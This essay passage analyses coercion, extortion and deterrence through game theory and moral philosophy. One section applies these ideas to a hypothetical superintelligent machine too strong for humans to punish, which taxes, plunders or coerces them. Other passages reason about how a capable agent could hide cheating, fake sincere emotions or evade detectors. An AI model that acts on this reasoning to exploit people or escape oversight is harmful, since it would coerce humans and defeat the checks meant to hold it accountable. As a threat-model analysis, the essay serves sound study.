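A builder who cannot bribe an inspector may threaten him instead. If the threat works, the inspector signs the form to avoid a beating rather than to get money.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes coercion by threat from brute force. A burglar can carry off a safe without the owner's help, but a robber who wants the combination has to make the owner reveal it. Threats can therefore obtain things that strength alone cannot, such as a signature, a password or a day's work.

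A coercive threat works only if the victim knows what the coercer wants, fears the penalty more than complying, and believes that complying will avert it. Blackmailers often have trouble meeting the last condition. If a blackmailer can keep copies of compromising photographs, the victim may expect further demands and see no point in paying the first.

### Making a threat believable

Suppose a racketeer demands $1,000 from a shopkeeper and threatens to burn down the shop. The fire would cost the shopkeeper $20,000 and the racketeer $2,000, allowing for the racketeer's chance of prison. The shopkeeper will pay if the threat seems credible. But if the shopkeeper refuses, the racketeer gains nothing by starting the fire and loses $2,000, so a selfish racketeer would not start it, and a shopkeeper who foresees this will refuse to pay.

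Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes several ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would be costly. A racketeer can stake a reputation on the threat. If 30 other shops on the street each pay $1,000 a month, burning one shop protects an income of $30,000 a month. The racketeer can also hire an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, start with small punishments and work up, or seem too vengeful to care about the cost. Repeated dealings, which help keep traders honest, therefore also make an extortionist's threats more believable.

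When a threat succeeds, the coercer doesn't have to carry it out. If a shopkeeper pays a racketeer, the shop stays open and the racketeer never risks arrest for arson. Schelling's example from war is Denmark, which came through the Second World War virtually unharmed by European standards because the Danes submitted to the threat of violence. This is a problem for premise 1 of the prudential argument, which relies on wrongdoing to cause damage and provoke resistance, because a credible threat can bring in money for years with little of either.

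Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat hurts the coercer when it fails. It may fail because the coercer misjudged what the victim cares about, or because the victim didn't understand the message. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares coercers to poker players, who can see their own cards but not anyone else's.

One remedy is to threaten a chance of harm instead of certain harm. If the racketeer could commit to a 6 percent chance of burning the shop, refusing would still cost the shopkeeper more on average than paying.

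| | Certain fire | 6 percent chance of fire |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper's expected loss from refusing | $20,000 | $1,200 |
| Racketeer's expected cost after a refusal | $2,000 | $120 |
| Threat is profitable if the chance of refusal is below | 33% | 89% |

The smaller threat may be refused more often, and it is hard to commit to a probability. Schelling gives an example of how someone might do it. A driver whose hitchhiker has pulled a gun speeds up until there is a real danger of a crash, and slows down only when the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver need not be willing to crash on purpose, but may crash by accident before the hitchhiker gives in.

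A coercer who understands the victim well can make smaller threats and fewer mistakes. Intelligence may therefore make coercion both less destructive and more profitable.

### Refusing every threat

A racketeer has no reason to threaten a shopkeeper if he knows the shopkeeper will never pay. Some institutions help people commit to resisting threats. Schelling mentions time locks on bank vaults, which prevent staff from opening the vault for a robber, and compulsory secret ballots, which protect voters because nobody can check whether they voted as they were told.

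Without such a device, a policy of refusing has the same weakness as the threat. Once the racketeer is standing in the shop with a can of petrol, paying $1,000 is better than losing $20,000. A racketeer who expects the shopkeeper to reason like this will make the demand. The shopkeeper must also commit before the racketeer does. If the shopkeeper announces a binding refusal after the racketeer has made a binding threat, the racketeer burns the shop and both lose.

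A racketeer who collects from a whole street may burn the shop of an owner who refuses to pay, as a warning to the others. That owner bears the entire loss, while any benefit from discouraging racketeers goes mostly to the neighbours. Resistance is therefore a public good, and each shopkeeper would prefer that someone else resist.

It can also be hard to tell a threat from ordinary bargaining. A wholesaler who will stop deliveries unless the price rises may be bullying the shopkeeper or losing money at the current price. A shopkeeper who refuses all such demands will lose honest suppliers too.

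Intelligence doesn't necessarily protect the victim. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance or obstinacy might be the best defence, because it is more convincing than pretence. A victim who always does whatever is best at the moment is easy to coerce. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that this work grew from the idea that power over an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself.

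### Extortion without a spoken threat

Some extortion needs no explicit threat. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose an unequal split just by how they respond to the previous round.

They used a game in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the victim gets nothing. Suppose Ann is the extortioner and Bob her victim. Let *a* and *b* be their average scores over a long game, and P the payoff from mutual defection. Ann can ensure that

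a − P = χ(b − P),

where χ, the *extortion factor*, is a number she chooses. With a factor of 3, Ann's surplus over mutual defection is three times Bob's, whatever Bob does.

To enforce this, Ann calculates (her payoff − 1) − 3 × (Bob's payoff − 1) for each possible result of a round and multiplies it by a fixed fraction, here one twenty-sixth. To get her chance of cooperating in the next round, she adds the product to 100 percent if she has just cooperated, or to zero if she has just defected.

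| Last round | Ann's payoff, Bob's payoff | Ann's calculation | Her chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 100% − 15% = 85% |
| Only Ann cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 100% − 50% = 50% |
| Only Bob cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0% + 27% = 27% |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0% |

Over a long game, Ann's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so her adjustments must average zero. The numbers in the third column must also average zero, because her adjustments are a fixed fraction of them. Her average surplus is therefore three times Bob's.

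If Bob cooperates in every round, Ann cooperates in about 64 percent of them. She averages 3.73 points and he averages 1.91. If he cooperates at random half the time, she averages 2.56 and he averages 1.52. If he always defects, they both average 1. Bob therefore scores the most by always cooperating, which is also best for Ann.

Ann has a reason to limit her demands, because Bob has less reason to cooperate as the factor rises. With a factor of 5, his full cooperation gives her a score of 3.94 and him 1.59. As the factor rises further, his best score approaches 1.

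Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of victim. One adjusts his play to raise his own score without thinking about Ann's strategy. In their simulations with a factor of 5, such a player always ended up giving Ann the highest score she could get. The other has a "theory of mind", meaning that he thinks Ann might change her strategy in response to his. He can refuse to cooperate, which reduces both their scores, in the hope that she will lower the factor.

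The game then resembles the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Understanding the scheme helps Bob only if Ann is paying attention. If she has fixed her strategy and stopped paying attention, his resistance is futile, according to Press and Dyson. Her advantage then comes from the kind of commitment that Schelling described.

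Bob could protect himself with tit for tat, which gives both players the same average score in a long game. Ann's formula allows equal scores only if both are 1, so Bob would give up 0.91 points a round to deprive Ann of 2.73. *Press-Dyson Analysis of Asynchronous, Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* (Young, 2017) found that tit for tat is also an efficient defence when the players take turns.

If both players understand these strategies, they may be able to use them to maintain cooperation. A player can use a related strategy to fix the other's score at any level between 1 and 3. Press suggests that the players could agree to set each other's scores at 3, and to lower a player's score temporarily after a violation, so that neither could gain by cheating. But if Ann and Bob both insist on twice the other's surplus, neither gets any.

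### People against extortioners

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested these strategies on 60 German biology students. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. Half faced extortioners, and the rest faced *generous* programs, which accepted the larger part of any loss when cooperation broke down.

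Students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round, whichever program they played against. If they had all done so, the extortioners would have earned more than the generous programs. But students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds with extortioners and 68 percent with generous programs. The extortioners outscored the students they played but earned only 19 to 21 euro cents a round, while the generous programs earned about 24.

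In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all, compared with only one of the 30 facing generous programs. Refusing punished the program but also hurt the student. Against the strongly extortionate program, cooperating 10 percent less often cost a student about 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents.

Two years later, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) reported a contrary result. An earlier version, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), suggested that the German students might not have had enough opportunity to learn. Hilbe and colleagues had considered this explanation but doubted it, because students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar rewards for cooperating.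 More than half of the students also said that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

This disagreement about why people resist extortion affects the prudential argument. If they resist because they haven't yet worked out what is in their interest, more intelligent victims would give in sooner and extortion would become more profitable. If they resist because they object to unfairness, a selfish extortioner has reason to fear resistance, but only because the victims are not purely selfish.

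People also try extortion themselves. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that players succeeded only in games where extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down.

Extortioners may not reform even when their victims keep resisting. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* describes an experiment in which players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players, though a €10 bonus for winning made extortion profitable overall. Opponents often retaliated, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative.

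Extortion was more profitable when one side had more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners, which made it risky for those partners to protest. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 acted as extortioners. They cooperated in 37 percent of rounds, while their partners cooperated in 59 percent. The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for the other powerful players. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents, when they could have expected 22.1 with a powerful player who didn't extort.

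### Extortion in a large population

Extortion has another weakness when players copy those who succeed. As more players copy an extortioner, extortioners meet each other more often, and when they do, they earn no more than two players who always defect would.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied populations whose members copy successful strategies. In simulations with 100 players, populations that began with extortion evolved towards generosity. Generous players lose a little to anyone who takes advantage of them but do very well with each other. Extortion succeeded only in very small populations. (In a population of two, a player can come out ahead simply by dragging the other down.)

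Too much generosity is also unstable. Stewart and Plotkin showed that, in a population of N players, a generous strategy can resist every rival if, when cooperation fails, the opponent loses at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) as much as the generous player. With 100 players, that fraction is about 0.51, so the generous player can accept nearly twice the opponent's loss, but not more. This result assumes that payoff differences only weakly affect whom players copy.

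*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes strategies that cooperate fully with copies of themselves but never let an opponent outscore them. Unlike the generous strategies, they compete successfully in populations of any size.

These findings explain why a society might not fill up with extortioners, but they are much less relevant to a single extortioner whose methods nobody copies. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortioners can do well if they stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their victims change theirs. A powerful and unique agent could meet that condition without ever facing another extortioner.

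### Bandits who stay

All of these victims could refuse to cooperate, but some takers don't need the victim's consent and are too strong for anyone to punish. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that even they may have a selfish reason for restraint. A roving bandit takes everything in a village and moves on, because anything left behind would go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit who keeps the others away does better by taking a regular share, so that the villagers have a reason to plant next year's crop.

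Olson called this an "encompassing interest". A ruler who takes 40 percent of the harvest gains 40 cents from every extra dollar of output. If an irrigation channel costs $10 and adds $30 to the harvest, the ruler receives $12 and has reason to build it. Like the owner of a large part of a lake, the ruler bears enough of the damage to make restraint worthwhile.

Suppose full plunder yields G once and ruins the village, which then yields only g in each later year. Moderate taking yields M every year. A ruler with a discount factor of δ can compare the two in the same way as a player deciding whether to cheat a grim partner. Moderation is at least as good when

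M/(1 − δ) ≥ G + δg/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to

δ ≥ (G − M)/(G − g).

| | G | M | g | Discount factor needed for moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| The ruler can take only a little without causing ruin | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.89 |
| The village has large savings to seize | 1,000 | 40 | 10 | 0.97 |
| A ruined village still yields a fair amount | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.86 |
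| The ruler earns more once the villagers are gone | 100 | 40 | 50 | Plunder is always better |

In the starting case, a perfectly patient ruler should be moderate if the chance of losing power is at most one in three each year. A ruler who expects to be gone next year, however intelligent, has the incentives of a roving bandit.

The tax rate that is best for the ruler can still be very bad for the villagers. Suppose they would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and 1 unit less for every percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most by taxing them at 50 percent. The villagers then produce 50 units and keep 25, so they lose 75 while the ruler gains 25.

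### A machine too strong to punish

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this logic to the selfish superintelligent machine mentioned earlier. In the model, the machine wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. Thompson first assumes that people can punish the machine, then removes their advantages one at a time.

The machine trades rather than steals as long as people can credibly threaten to punish theft. The threat is credible only if punishing the machine would harm people less than tolerating the theft. A machine that steals small amounts may therefore go unpunished.

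Suppose next that the machine is too strong to punish but has rivals. If it takes everything, people can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The inequality above then applies again, where g is now what the machine can still take after they move. A patient machine therefore takes a moderate amount. It never trades, because it can take zinc without paying. Competition no longer protects people if the rivals collude.

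If people can't leave, the machine taxes them by the same rule as Olson's stationary bandit. Thompson expects it to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Since patience discourages plunder, Thompson warns that building machines to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could encourage plunder. But a machine will give little weight to the future if it expects a newer one to displace it soon.

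Finally, Thompson considers a machine that has only one chance to take anything. The model follows Peter Leeson's 2007 study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Producers facing stronger traders kept little worth stealing and had the traders pay first and collect the goods later. People facing the machine could likewise produce only enough zinc for themselves until it paid for more.

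If the machine pays in advance, it must wait for delivery, so it again needs some patience. If the zinc is worth 50 to it after payment, and ignoring people and doing something else is worth 40, it pays only if its discount factor is at least 40/50, or 0.8. If people took the payment and produced nothing, the machine would come back and take what little they had.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can't punish the machine, they can't leave, and the machine is impatient. But in the skimming and taxation cases, an intelligent and patient machine prefers permanent theft to both plunder and trade. Because it plans ahead, it conserves its victims, much as a farmer conserves a herd.

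The argument from payment in advance also leaves out coercion. In its example, the machine can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but it can't threaten to hurt them unless they produce more. A machine can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced yet, but it can use threats to make people produce it. Slave-owners, for example, forced people to work and did not usually pay them in advance.

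Thompson discusses slavery as a form of rule by a stationary bandit. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output enough, and would avoid torture that lowered it. By the same reasoning, an owner would use any cruelty that raised output.

A ruler might get more in the long run by agreeing to limits on its own power. According to Thompson, a fixed tax schedule or a cap on the machine's share could encourage people to produce more, leaving the machine better off. But it is difficult to make such a promise believable. Schelling points out that a corporation's "right to be sued" is valuable because it lets others trust the corporation's promises. A machine that nobody can punish cannot offer this right, though it may be able to build trust by keeping small promises first.

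### Victims who are worth less than their land

The case for moderation depends on people's output being worth more to the taker than the resources they use up. In the last row of the earlier table, the villagers yield 40 a year, but the ruler could make 50 a year from their land without them. Greater patience then makes the villagers worse off, because a more patient ruler puts more value on future years of using the land.

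Schelling illustrates the difference between coercion and brute force with American violence against Native peoples. Raiding Comanche villages to make the inhabitants behave was coercion, because they had some way to avoid further harm. When people were killed for their land, the killers had no use for their future obedience, so this was brute force.

Thompson replies that a machine would value human work because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising. Suppose the machine could spend an hour making 100 tonnes of zinc or doing engineering that it values as highly as 1,000 tonnes of zinc. For each tonne it makes, it gives up engineering worth 10 tonnes. If people will supply zinc for less than that, the machine does better to buy it from them.

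Comparative advantage shows how two parties can gain by dividing their work, but it assumes that both will be there to do it. It therefore doesn't show that the stronger party gains by keeping the weaker one alive. Suppose a person supplies a machine with 10 tonnes of zinc a year but uses land and energy that could run a simple robot producing 50. The machine can replace the person with the robot and still spend all its own time on engineering. Human work keeps its value only if the machine has no more productive use for the same resources.

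Thompson also considers a machine that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. People could offer to pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. They would need something the machine wanted and couldn't simply take, and a way to hold it to the agreement.

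## Punishment, concealment and lawful alternatives

Most thieves and swindlers are much weaker than the state they live under. The state can punish them if it can find out who they are.

### When an offence pays

In *Crime and Punishment*, published in 1968 and reprinted in 1974, the economist Gary Becker analysed crime in the same way as any other use of a person's time. In this model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by doing something else. (Utility measures how much someone values an outcome.) If an offence brings in Y, the chance of conviction is p and the punishment is as bad as losing f, the expected utility is

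pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y).

For someone who values every dollar equally, this is Y − pf. In Becker's model, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

In this model, intelligence may raise a person's lawful income, lower the chance of conviction or increase the takings. Suppose a fraud takes a month and brings in $8,000, while a month of lawful work pays $3,000. The chance of conviction is 20 percent, and the penalty is ten months in prison, which costs $30,000 in lost wages. The expected penalty is therefore $6,000, so the fraud's expected gain is $2,000, which is $1,000 less than lawful work pays.

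| | Lawful pay | Takings | Chance of conviction | Cost of prison | Expected gain from fraud | Gain compared with lawful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $3,000 | $8,000 | 20% | $30,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 |
| Lawful pay doubles | $6,000 | $8,000 | 20% | $60,000 | −$4,000 | −$10,000 |
| Chance of conviction halves | $3,000 | $8,000 | 10% | $30,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Takings double | $3,000 | $16,000 | 20% | $30,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
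| All three change | $6,000 | $16,000 | 10% | $60,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

Higher lawful pay discourages fraud in two ways. Someone who spends a month on a fraud instead of working gives up more wages, and, as Becker points out, a prison sentence costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

When lawful pay and the takings from fraud both double, fraud is the better choice only if the chance of conviction is below about 17 percent. Whether a cleverer person could get the chance of conviction that low depends on the crime and on the police. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether intelligence makes crime more or less attractive.

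Many people commit fraud while keeping a lawful job. An accountant who embezzles from an employer still earns a salary, which is a reason to stay honest only if getting caught would end it. The job also gives the accountant the opportunity to steal. People who do well in lawful careers often have more to lose, but they may also have access to much larger sums.

### Certainty and severity

Doubling the chance of conviction raises the expected penalty, pf, as much as doubling the sentence does, but in practice the two don't seem to deter people equally. *Deterrence*, a review of the research, reports far more support for the effect of certainty than for that of severity. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that the risk of punishment often influences behaviour, and that the most important factor is how certain people think punishment is.

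Harsher prisons don't seem to reform prisoners. According to the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence*, scientists have found no evidence that severe punishment "chastens" offenders, and prison may make them more likely to reoffend, partly because they can learn from other criminals.

Becker cites early estimates from American states, covering seven serious crimes. States where convictions were more likely or punishments heavier had less crime, and the likelihood of conviction usually mattered more. These comparisons are weak evidence, because a wave of crime can overwhelm the police and lower the conviction rate, which makes it look as if the low rate caused the crime. A state that records more of its crimes will also appear to have more crime and fewer convictions per crime.

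Researchers have suggested several reasons why certainty matters more than severity, and these reasons have different implications for an intelligent agent. Becker's explanation is that offenders like risk. Someone who dislikes risk would fear a 20 percent chance of losing $60,000 more than a 40 percent chance of losing $30,000, and so would respond more to severity. People who like risk may choose crime even if it pays less on average than lawful work. If Becker is right, low average earnings from crime don't show that criminals have miscalculated.

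Another possible reason is impatience. To someone who gives each year 80 percent as much weight as the one before, doubling a five-year sentence makes it only about a third worse. At 95 percent, doubling makes it 77 percent worse. Longer sentences should therefore deter a patient agent more than a typical offender.

*Deterrence* also discusses informal penalties, such as other people's disapproval. Suppose a conviction costs an offender $20,000 in lost friends and business, on top of a sentence equivalent to $30,000. With a 20 percent chance of conviction, the expected cost is $10,000. Doubling the chance raises it to $20,000, but doubling the sentence raises it only to $16,000. An offender with no friends or business to lose lacks this extra reason to fear conviction.

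This is a problem for the prudential argument, because careful planning can weaken the deterrent with the most support. Only crime records can show how often more capable offenders escape conviction.

Better information can weaken deterrence too. Suppose people stay honest because they believe the fraud in the starting case carries a 20 percent chance of conviction, when the true figure is 5 percent. Someone who knew the true figure would expect to gain $6,500 from the fraud, more than twice a month's lawful pay.

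### Undetected cheating in a repeated game

Concealment also changes the calculations for repeated games, which so far have assumed that the victim discovers every betrayal. Suppose instead that the victim discovers a betrayal with probability q and then defects forever. Otherwise, the victim may notice a loss but attribute it to bad luck.

Let T be the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. A single betrayal gains T − R now. If the partner discovers it, the cheat loses R − P in every later round, which is worth δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) today. Honesty is at least as good when

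T − R ≤ qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

The same condition applies to someone who plans to cheat in every round until caught, because each betrayal carries the same risk and possible loss.

With the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.75, the right-hand side is 69q. The temptation is 2 points, so q only has to be about 3 percent. If the prize for cheating rises from 50 to 80, the temptation is 32 points and q has to be about 46 percent.

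| Prize for cheating | Detection needed if δ = 0.5 | If δ = 0.75 | If δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9% | 3% | 1% |
| 60 | 52% | 17% | 6% |
| 80 | Not even 100% is enough | 46% | 15% |
| 100 | Not even 100% is enough | 75% | 25% |
| 150 | Not even 100% is enough | Not even 100% is enough | 49% |

Petty cheating between regular partners is therefore easy to deter, even if most of it goes unnoticed. This may help explain why the students in the laboratory games found honesty worthwhile. Deterring a large fraud requires either a long relationship or a good chance of discovery.

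Patience can deter theft, but skill at concealment weakens that deterrent. When the prize is 80 and the chance of detection is 50 percent, a discount factor of 0.74 (higher means more patient) is enough to keep a selfish player honest. If the player learns to halve the chance of detection, the required discount factor rises to 0.85. An agent that becomes both more patient and better at hiding its thefts could therefore become more or less honest.

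### The ring and the craftsman

When q is zero, no future loss can deter any profitable betrayal. Plato explores this case in *The Republic* through a character called Glaucon, who argues that people value justice only as a compromise. Glaucon says the best outcome for a person is to do wrong without punishment, and the worst is to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. People who can't secure the first agree to laws that protect them from the second. He then tells the story of the shepherd's ring of invisibility and claims that a just man and an unjust man would behave the same way if each had such a ring.

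Glaucon also describes a perfectly unjust man who needs no magic. Like a skilled pilot or doctor, he knows his limits, stays within them and recovers from his mistakes. He keeps a reputation for justice while committing the greatest wrongs. He is intelligent in the sense relevant here, and he uses his intelligence to commit crimes without being punished.

Glaucon's argument assumes that other people judge character only by appearances, which a capable person can control completely. Even if nobody has such control in practice, a selfish agent still has a reason to steal, bribe or coerce whenever the expected gain outweighs the remaining risk of punishment.

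Socrates, Plato's main speaker, argues instead that the just person is happier. Case (2022) explains in *Why be Moral?* that Plato thought people should do what is right even if they could escape punishment. Socrates may be right about humans who feel guilt or need honest friendships, but his argument gives an agent no reason to be honest if its well-being doesn't depend on either.

### Hobbes and other people's mistakes

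Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on the threat of exclusion from society. In the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he admits that others may mistakenly accept a promise-breaker as an ally. But the promise-breaker can't reasonably count on such mistakes, so breaking the agreement is irrational even if he gets away with it.

This reply assumes that other people can usually identify a promise-breaker, and that the promise-breaker can't predict when they won't. Kiesselbach (2010), in *Hobbes's Struggle with Contractual Obligation*, objects that the argument covers only people whose breach becomes public. The Foole can agree that open treachery is foolish and still recommend secret treachery. Kiesselbach notes that Hobbes's 1668 Latin edition leaves out the suggestion that a promise-breaker openly declares his view, and thinks Hobbes had recognised the weakness.

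Other readers have tried to strengthen the reply. Kiesselbach describes Kavka's proposal that people should choose general rules instead of judging each case, because they can't trust their calculations when a mistake could be disastrous. That is good advice for someone who can't tell safe betrayals from dangerous ones. It becomes less persuasive as an agent's predictions improve, since an intelligent agent might learn to predict other people's mistakes.

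Another reason Hobbes gives against seizing power by rebellion is that a successful rebel teaches others to do the same. This is a real danger to a ruler who must live among potential rivals, and it doesn't depend on secrecy. The argument doesn't apply to a small undetected theft, which sets no example for others.

### Hume's sensible knave

David Hume described a more careful version of the Foole in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). His "sensible knave" accepts that honesty is usually the best policy but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". The knave thinks that one well-chosen betrayal will add a lot to his fortune without noticeably damaging society.

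Hume admits that it is hard to find an answer that would satisfy a knave who can cheat without being caught. His main reply is that most decent people hate treachery too much to be tempted by profit, and that a clear conscience matters more to happiness than the "worthless toys and gewgaws" that cheating can buy. But by Hume's own account, someone who feels no reluctance to cheat has lost a considerable motive to be honest.

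Hume's second reply is more useful to the prudential argument. He says that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation often give in to a tempting opportunity and lose their reputation for good. This assumes that people who conceal a bad character will eventually expose it through poor self-control, so it would not apply to an agent with perfect self-control.

A very clever knave could still misjudge the risks. Suppose each safe-looking betrayal brings in $1,000 and exposure would cost $40,000. The knave gains $200 on average each time if the chance of exposure is 2 percent, but loses $200 on average if it is 3 percent. Someone who cheats 50 times at a 2 percent risk has about a 64 percent chance of being exposed at least once, so a knave may be caught before learning from experience which figure is correct. When gains are small and disasters are rare, a policy of honesty can be sensible even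 for a very clever agent. A betrayal worth $10,000, however, would be profitable on average at either level of risk.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that rational people would choose to be honest even when a particular act of cheating would benefit them. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he distinguishes two settings. Selfish calculation works well when a person chooses while everything else stays fixed, like a shopper who can't affect prices. But when people respond to what they expect from each other, egoists can end up further from their own goals than some non-egoists.

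Gauthier's alternative is a *constrained maximiser*, who cooperates with people expected to cooperate in return and defects against the rest. A constrained maximiser would keep a bargain with a likely cooperator even in a game with only one round. Doing so may benefit them because other people choose their partners by character. Gauthier thinks people are *translucent*, meaning others can often, though not always, tell what they intend.

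The standard payoffs show how much translucency the argument needs. Suppose half of a population are constrained maximisers, the other half always defect, and they meet in random pairs for a single round. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80 percent of the time, and otherwise both defect. The constrained maximisers earn more than the defectors as long as the defectors fool them in fewer than 48 percent of their meetings. If the prize for cheating rises from 50 to 100, the limit falls to 21 percent, and with a prize of 1,000 it is about 2 percent. An agent that can fake sincerity even occasionally would do better as a cheat when the prize is large.

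The philosopher Derek Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts for the sake of argument that people can't deceive each other, but denies that it is rational to act on every disposition that is useful to have. He imagines sharing a desert island with a man who threatens to explode a bomb to get his own way. Parfit's best protection may be to become someone who ignores threats. If the man has a lapse and threatens him for a coconut anyway, ignoring the threat would kill them both. Parfit thinks it would clearly be irrational to refuse, even though the disposition was worth acquiring.

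According to Parfit, Gauthier shows at most that it is useful to be trustworthy while negotiating an agreement. Someone who could briefly lose this trait and secretly break a promise would do even better. Gauthier's argument is therefore strongest for agents that can't easily change their own character.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case works only for one rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers, because nobody can take the others' rules for granted if everyone chooses a strategy rationally. According to *Rational Deliberation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gauthier later came to think that the usual theory of rational choice was mistaken and should be replaced by one based on cooperation and on outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. That would make honesty rational by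 redefining "rational", and an agent that maximised its own payoff could ignore the new definition.

Computer programs that can read each other before they move come closer to full transparency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two that the philosopher Peter Danielson designed for a single prisoner's dilemma. One resembles a constrained maximiser and cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate. The other, a *reciprocal cooperator*, cooperates only with programs that would defect if it didn't, so it defects against any program that would cooperate regardless. Transparency can therefore expose unconditional cooperators to exploitation, although it protects those who can make their cooperation conditional.

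### Frank's honest emotions

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that emotions such as guilt, love and anger commit people to acts that would not otherwise be in their interests. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating a friend will refuse to do it even if the friend would never know. If this feeling shows in the person's face and voice, others will seek them out as a partner for ventures where cheating would be easy to hide.

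Frank assumes that observers can read such signals better than chance and that the signals are hard to fake, because people don't fully control their expressions. In an experiment by Frank and two colleagues, students talked in small groups for half an hour and then predicted, with better than chance accuracy, who would cheat them in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the students were not practised swindlers, and the stakes were small.

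The usual objection is that a valuable signal attracts imitators. If an honest manner wins contracts, dishonest people have a reason to adopt one. Careful observers can limit this, but checking takes effort, and people have less reason to check when cheats are rare.

Frank's account explains how people who truly care about honesty can prosper, which gives a selfish person a reason to want a conscience. Someone who has a conscience no longer stays honest out of self-interest alone. But if a selfish agent can produce the right expressions without the feelings, Frank's argument gives it a reason to fake them rather than acquire a conscience.

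### More intelligent detectors

Investigators can also become more capable. Becker noted that fingerprinting, wiretapping, computers and lie detectors make it cheaper to catch offenders. The results below assume that, as in the contest model, the chance of detection equals the detector's skill divided by the combined skill of detector and cheat. They use the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.75.

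| | Chance of detection | Largest prize for cheating that is deterred |
|---|---|---|
| Equal skill | 50% | 82.5 |
| Only the cheat's skill doubles | 33% | 71 |
| Only the detector's skill doubles | 67% | 94 |
| Both double | 50% | 82.5 |

If greater intelligence also gives cheats access to larger gains, detectors have to improve faster than cheats to keep up. The second row covers a single agent that becomes much more intelligent than everyone else, and the third covers a society whose auditors and police improve faster than its criminals.

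Deterrence also depends on not accusing the innocent, because people gain less from honesty if they may be punished anyway. When the prize is 80 and there are no false accusations, the chance of detection must be at least 46 percent to deter cheating. If an honest player also has a 5 percent chance in each round of losing the partner's trust by mistake, the required chance rises to 58 percent. Investigators who are better at telling fraud from bad luck can therefore strengthen deterrence even if they catch no more cheats. A clever cheat may try to weaken deterrence by planting evidence against others.

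Even excellent detectors are unlikely to catch everyone, because detection costs money. Becker sought the level of enforcement that minimises the combined cost of crime, policing and punishment. Beyond some point, catching another offender costs more than it saves, so a society that adopted this level would deliberately let some offences go unpunished. An intelligent thief could look for kinds of theft that nobody thinks are worth investigating.

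One cheaper option is to catch fewer offenders and punish them more severely. Becker suggests that this explains the harsh punishments and low conviction rates of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Britain and America. But no penalty can take more than the offender has to lose. If a theft brings in $1 million and the worst available punishment is equivalent to losing $2 million, the chance of punishment must be at least 50 percent to deter a risk-neutral thief.

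Better detectors may also solve old crimes if the evidence survives. If investigators have a 3 percent chance of solving a theft each year, they have a 46 percent chance of solving it within 20 years and a 95 percent chance within 100. An agent that expects to live for a very long time, and cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, has more reason to worry about this than a thief near the end of life. But it also has more time to destroy the evidence or to become so powerful that discovery no longer matters.

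## What crime records show about intelligence

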